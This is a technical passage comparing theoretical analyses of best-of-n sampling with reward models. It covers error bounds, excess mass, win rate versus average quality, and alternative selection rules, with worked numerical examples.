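A developer can also keep taking the top score but limit n. In their split-half test, Gui and colleagues chose the limit on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other. If the four top-scoring responses on the first half were correct less often than the 32 responses overall, they used the n that gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32.

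With the limit on n, accuracy rose by an average of 0.85 percentage points over 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points on the six failing ones. Those six account for the whole average gain, since 6 × 9.2 / 65 is 0.85. The limit did about as well as a version of soft best-of-n. For the four reward models whose best n was 1, the limit amounted to switching selection off. A better reward model would help more than the limit in these cases.

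Unlike Best-of-Tails, this method needs prompts with known correct answers, but the spread of the top scores alone was not enough to identify the failing cases.

### Two answers on whether best-of-n is optimal

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best choice of n, while Sriraman and Block proved that it is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, if n is well chosen. The two results use different assumptions and measure different things.

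| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate against a random response from the same language model |
| Error in the score | Mean squared difference from true quality | Average disagreement about which of two random responses is better |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in general, optimal for right-or-wrong quality | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
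| Best-of-n with very large n | Can fail | Can fail |

Both papers compare the selector with an ideal language model that writes good responses more often than the original model. Selection cannot match the ideal model if the original model almost never writes those responses. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty by the chi-squared divergence between the two models. Sriraman and Block use the *excess mass* E_M, the part of the ideal model's probability that remains uncovered after multiplying the original model's probability of each response by M. For example, suppose the ideal model writes a certain excellent letter 30% of the time and the original model writes it 0.1% of the time. With M = 64, the original model covers 6.4 of the 30 percentage points, so the letter adds 23.6 points to the excess mass.

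If ε is the pairwise error, Sriraman and Block show that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the ideal model's by at most a constant times

n ε ln(1/ε) + E_M, with M = n / ln(1/ε).

As n grows, the first term grows because a larger batch is more likely to return a response that the reward model overrates, while the second shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain an excellent response. They also prove that no rule that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times the smallest value of M ε + E_M over all M.

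The choice of error measure matters because a small error of one kind does not guarantee a small error of the other. Doubling every score preserves the order, so the pairwise error is zero, but the squared error can be huge. If most responses are almost equal in quality, tiny errors in the scores can put many pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero.

The measure of success matters more. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the scores have a mean squared error of 0.0001. One response in 100 could be scored 0.1 too high, or one in 10,000 could be scored 1 too high. A larger batch can include rarer and larger errors, so the possible loss in average quality keeps growing with batch size. A rule that limits the weight on overscored responses can do better, which is why the chi-squared rule has the advantage under Huang and colleagues' assumptions.

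Rare, extreme responses affect win rate much less than average quality. A response of enormous value that makes up 0.01% of the language model's output can change the average quality greatly, but ranking it wrongly affects only about 0.02% of random pairs. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier proof relied on such cases, so it does not carry over to win rates. They also show that when win rate is the goal, the chi-squared rule's shortfall can be larger than that of their simpler rule by any chosen factor.

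If quality is simply right or wrong, maximising accuracy also maximises the win rate, because the win rate is then 1/2 plus half the gain in accuracy over a random answer. Both papers find that best-of-n is optimal in this case if the scores also take only two values.

### Why a large batch can still fail

If no two scores are equal, a short calculation from a lemma in Sriraman and Block's paper gives a win-rate guarantee without hidden constants.

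1. Judged by the scores themselves, the selected response has a win rate of n/(n + 1). Together with the random response it is compared with, the batch makes n + 1 independent draws. The selected response loses only if the random one has the highest score of all, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1).
2. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, because the weight n u^(n−1) never exceeds n. Disagreements between the scores and true quality therefore become at most n times as common.
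3. The true win rate is therefore at least n/(n + 1) − nε.

With an error ε of 1%, this guarantee is highest at n = 9, where it is 81%. At n = 64 it is 34%, worse than the 50% of a random pick. The guarantee exceeds 50% only if ε is below about 8%, and many reward models misorder far more than 8% of pairs. Best-of-n can still work well with them, because the calculation assumes that the errors fall where they do the most harm.

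The guarantee is also uninformative when answers are either right or wrong and the reward model gives continuous scores. At least half of all pairs are then tied in true quality, and the definition counts half an error each time the model scores two tied answers differently. So even a reward model that scores every right answer above every wrong one has an ε of at least 25%.

To prevent the decline at large n, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of scores. No response then becomes more than about M times as likely as before, however large the batch, so the guarantee no longer worsens with n. But M must be chosen as carefully as n was. If the top 1% of scores all belong to worthless responses, M = 100 returns a worthless response nearly every time. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments with this rule. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain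 the usual choice where a decline at large n is not a concern.

The table compares four rules, each set to a 90% win rate when the scores are perfect. Scores are quantiles, and every rule except best-of-9 draws from a very large batch. The third column uses the earlier example, where quality runs from 0 to 1 and the top 1% of scores belong to worthless responses. The last column assumes perfect scores and exponential rewards with a mean of 1 logit.

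| Rule | Largest weight | Average quality, top 1% of scores wrong | Average reward, perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 9 | 0.81 | 2.83 logits |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 10 | 10 | 0.81 | 2.88 logits |
| Chi-squared rule, cutoff at the 70th percentile | 6.7 | 0.83 | 2.70 logits |
| Random pick from the top fifth | 5 | 0.85 | 2.61 logits |

The random pick from the top fifth puts the least weight on the top scores, so it loses the least when they are wrong. It also gains the least when they are right and the best responses are far better than the rest. A developer who compared only win rates under perfect scores would see no difference between the four rules.

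### What a high win rate can hide

With perfect scores and no ties, best-of-n has a true win rate of n/(n + 1) whether quality is bounded, light-tailed or heavy-tailed, because the win rate depends only on the order of the responses.

Suppose a faulty selector always returns the second-best of n = 64 responses. Its win rate is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 96.9%, compared with 98.5% for a perfect selector. If rewards are spread evenly over 4 logits, the second-best response's reward is on average 0.06 logits lower than the best one's. With the Pareto rewards used earlier, it is 2.4 logits lower. At n = 4,096, the two selectors' win rates differ by 0.02 percentage points, but with the Pareto rewards the second-best response is 9.6 logits worse.

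Sriraman and Block acknowledge this limit and prove that the loss in average quality can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error and the excess mass are both close to zero. In their example, the reward model gives the same top score to 1/M of all responses, of which a tiny share are worthless and the rest are extremely valuable. The ideal model avoids the worthless ones, but the selector cannot tell them from the valuable ones. If M is 64 and the worthless responses are 0.01% of the total, they make up 0.64% of the top group, so a random pick from that group loses 0.64% of the ideal model's average quality. This small fraction can be a large absolute loss only because quality has no upper limit.

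They defend win rate by arguing that developers usually observe only comparisons, which makes a numerical quality "a somewhat artificial construct". Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, comparisons determine differences in reward, though measuring large differences takes many comparisons.

Published win rates also depend on who judges and on what the selected response is compared with. The formula n/(n + 1) assumes that the response with higher true quality always wins. With Bradley-Terry noise, raters would prefer the best of the 64 evenly spread letters to a random one only about 83% of the time. Many benchmarks also compare responses with those of a different and often stronger language model. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to that case if the other model is at most L times as likely as the original to write any given response, but the error term grows by a factor of L.
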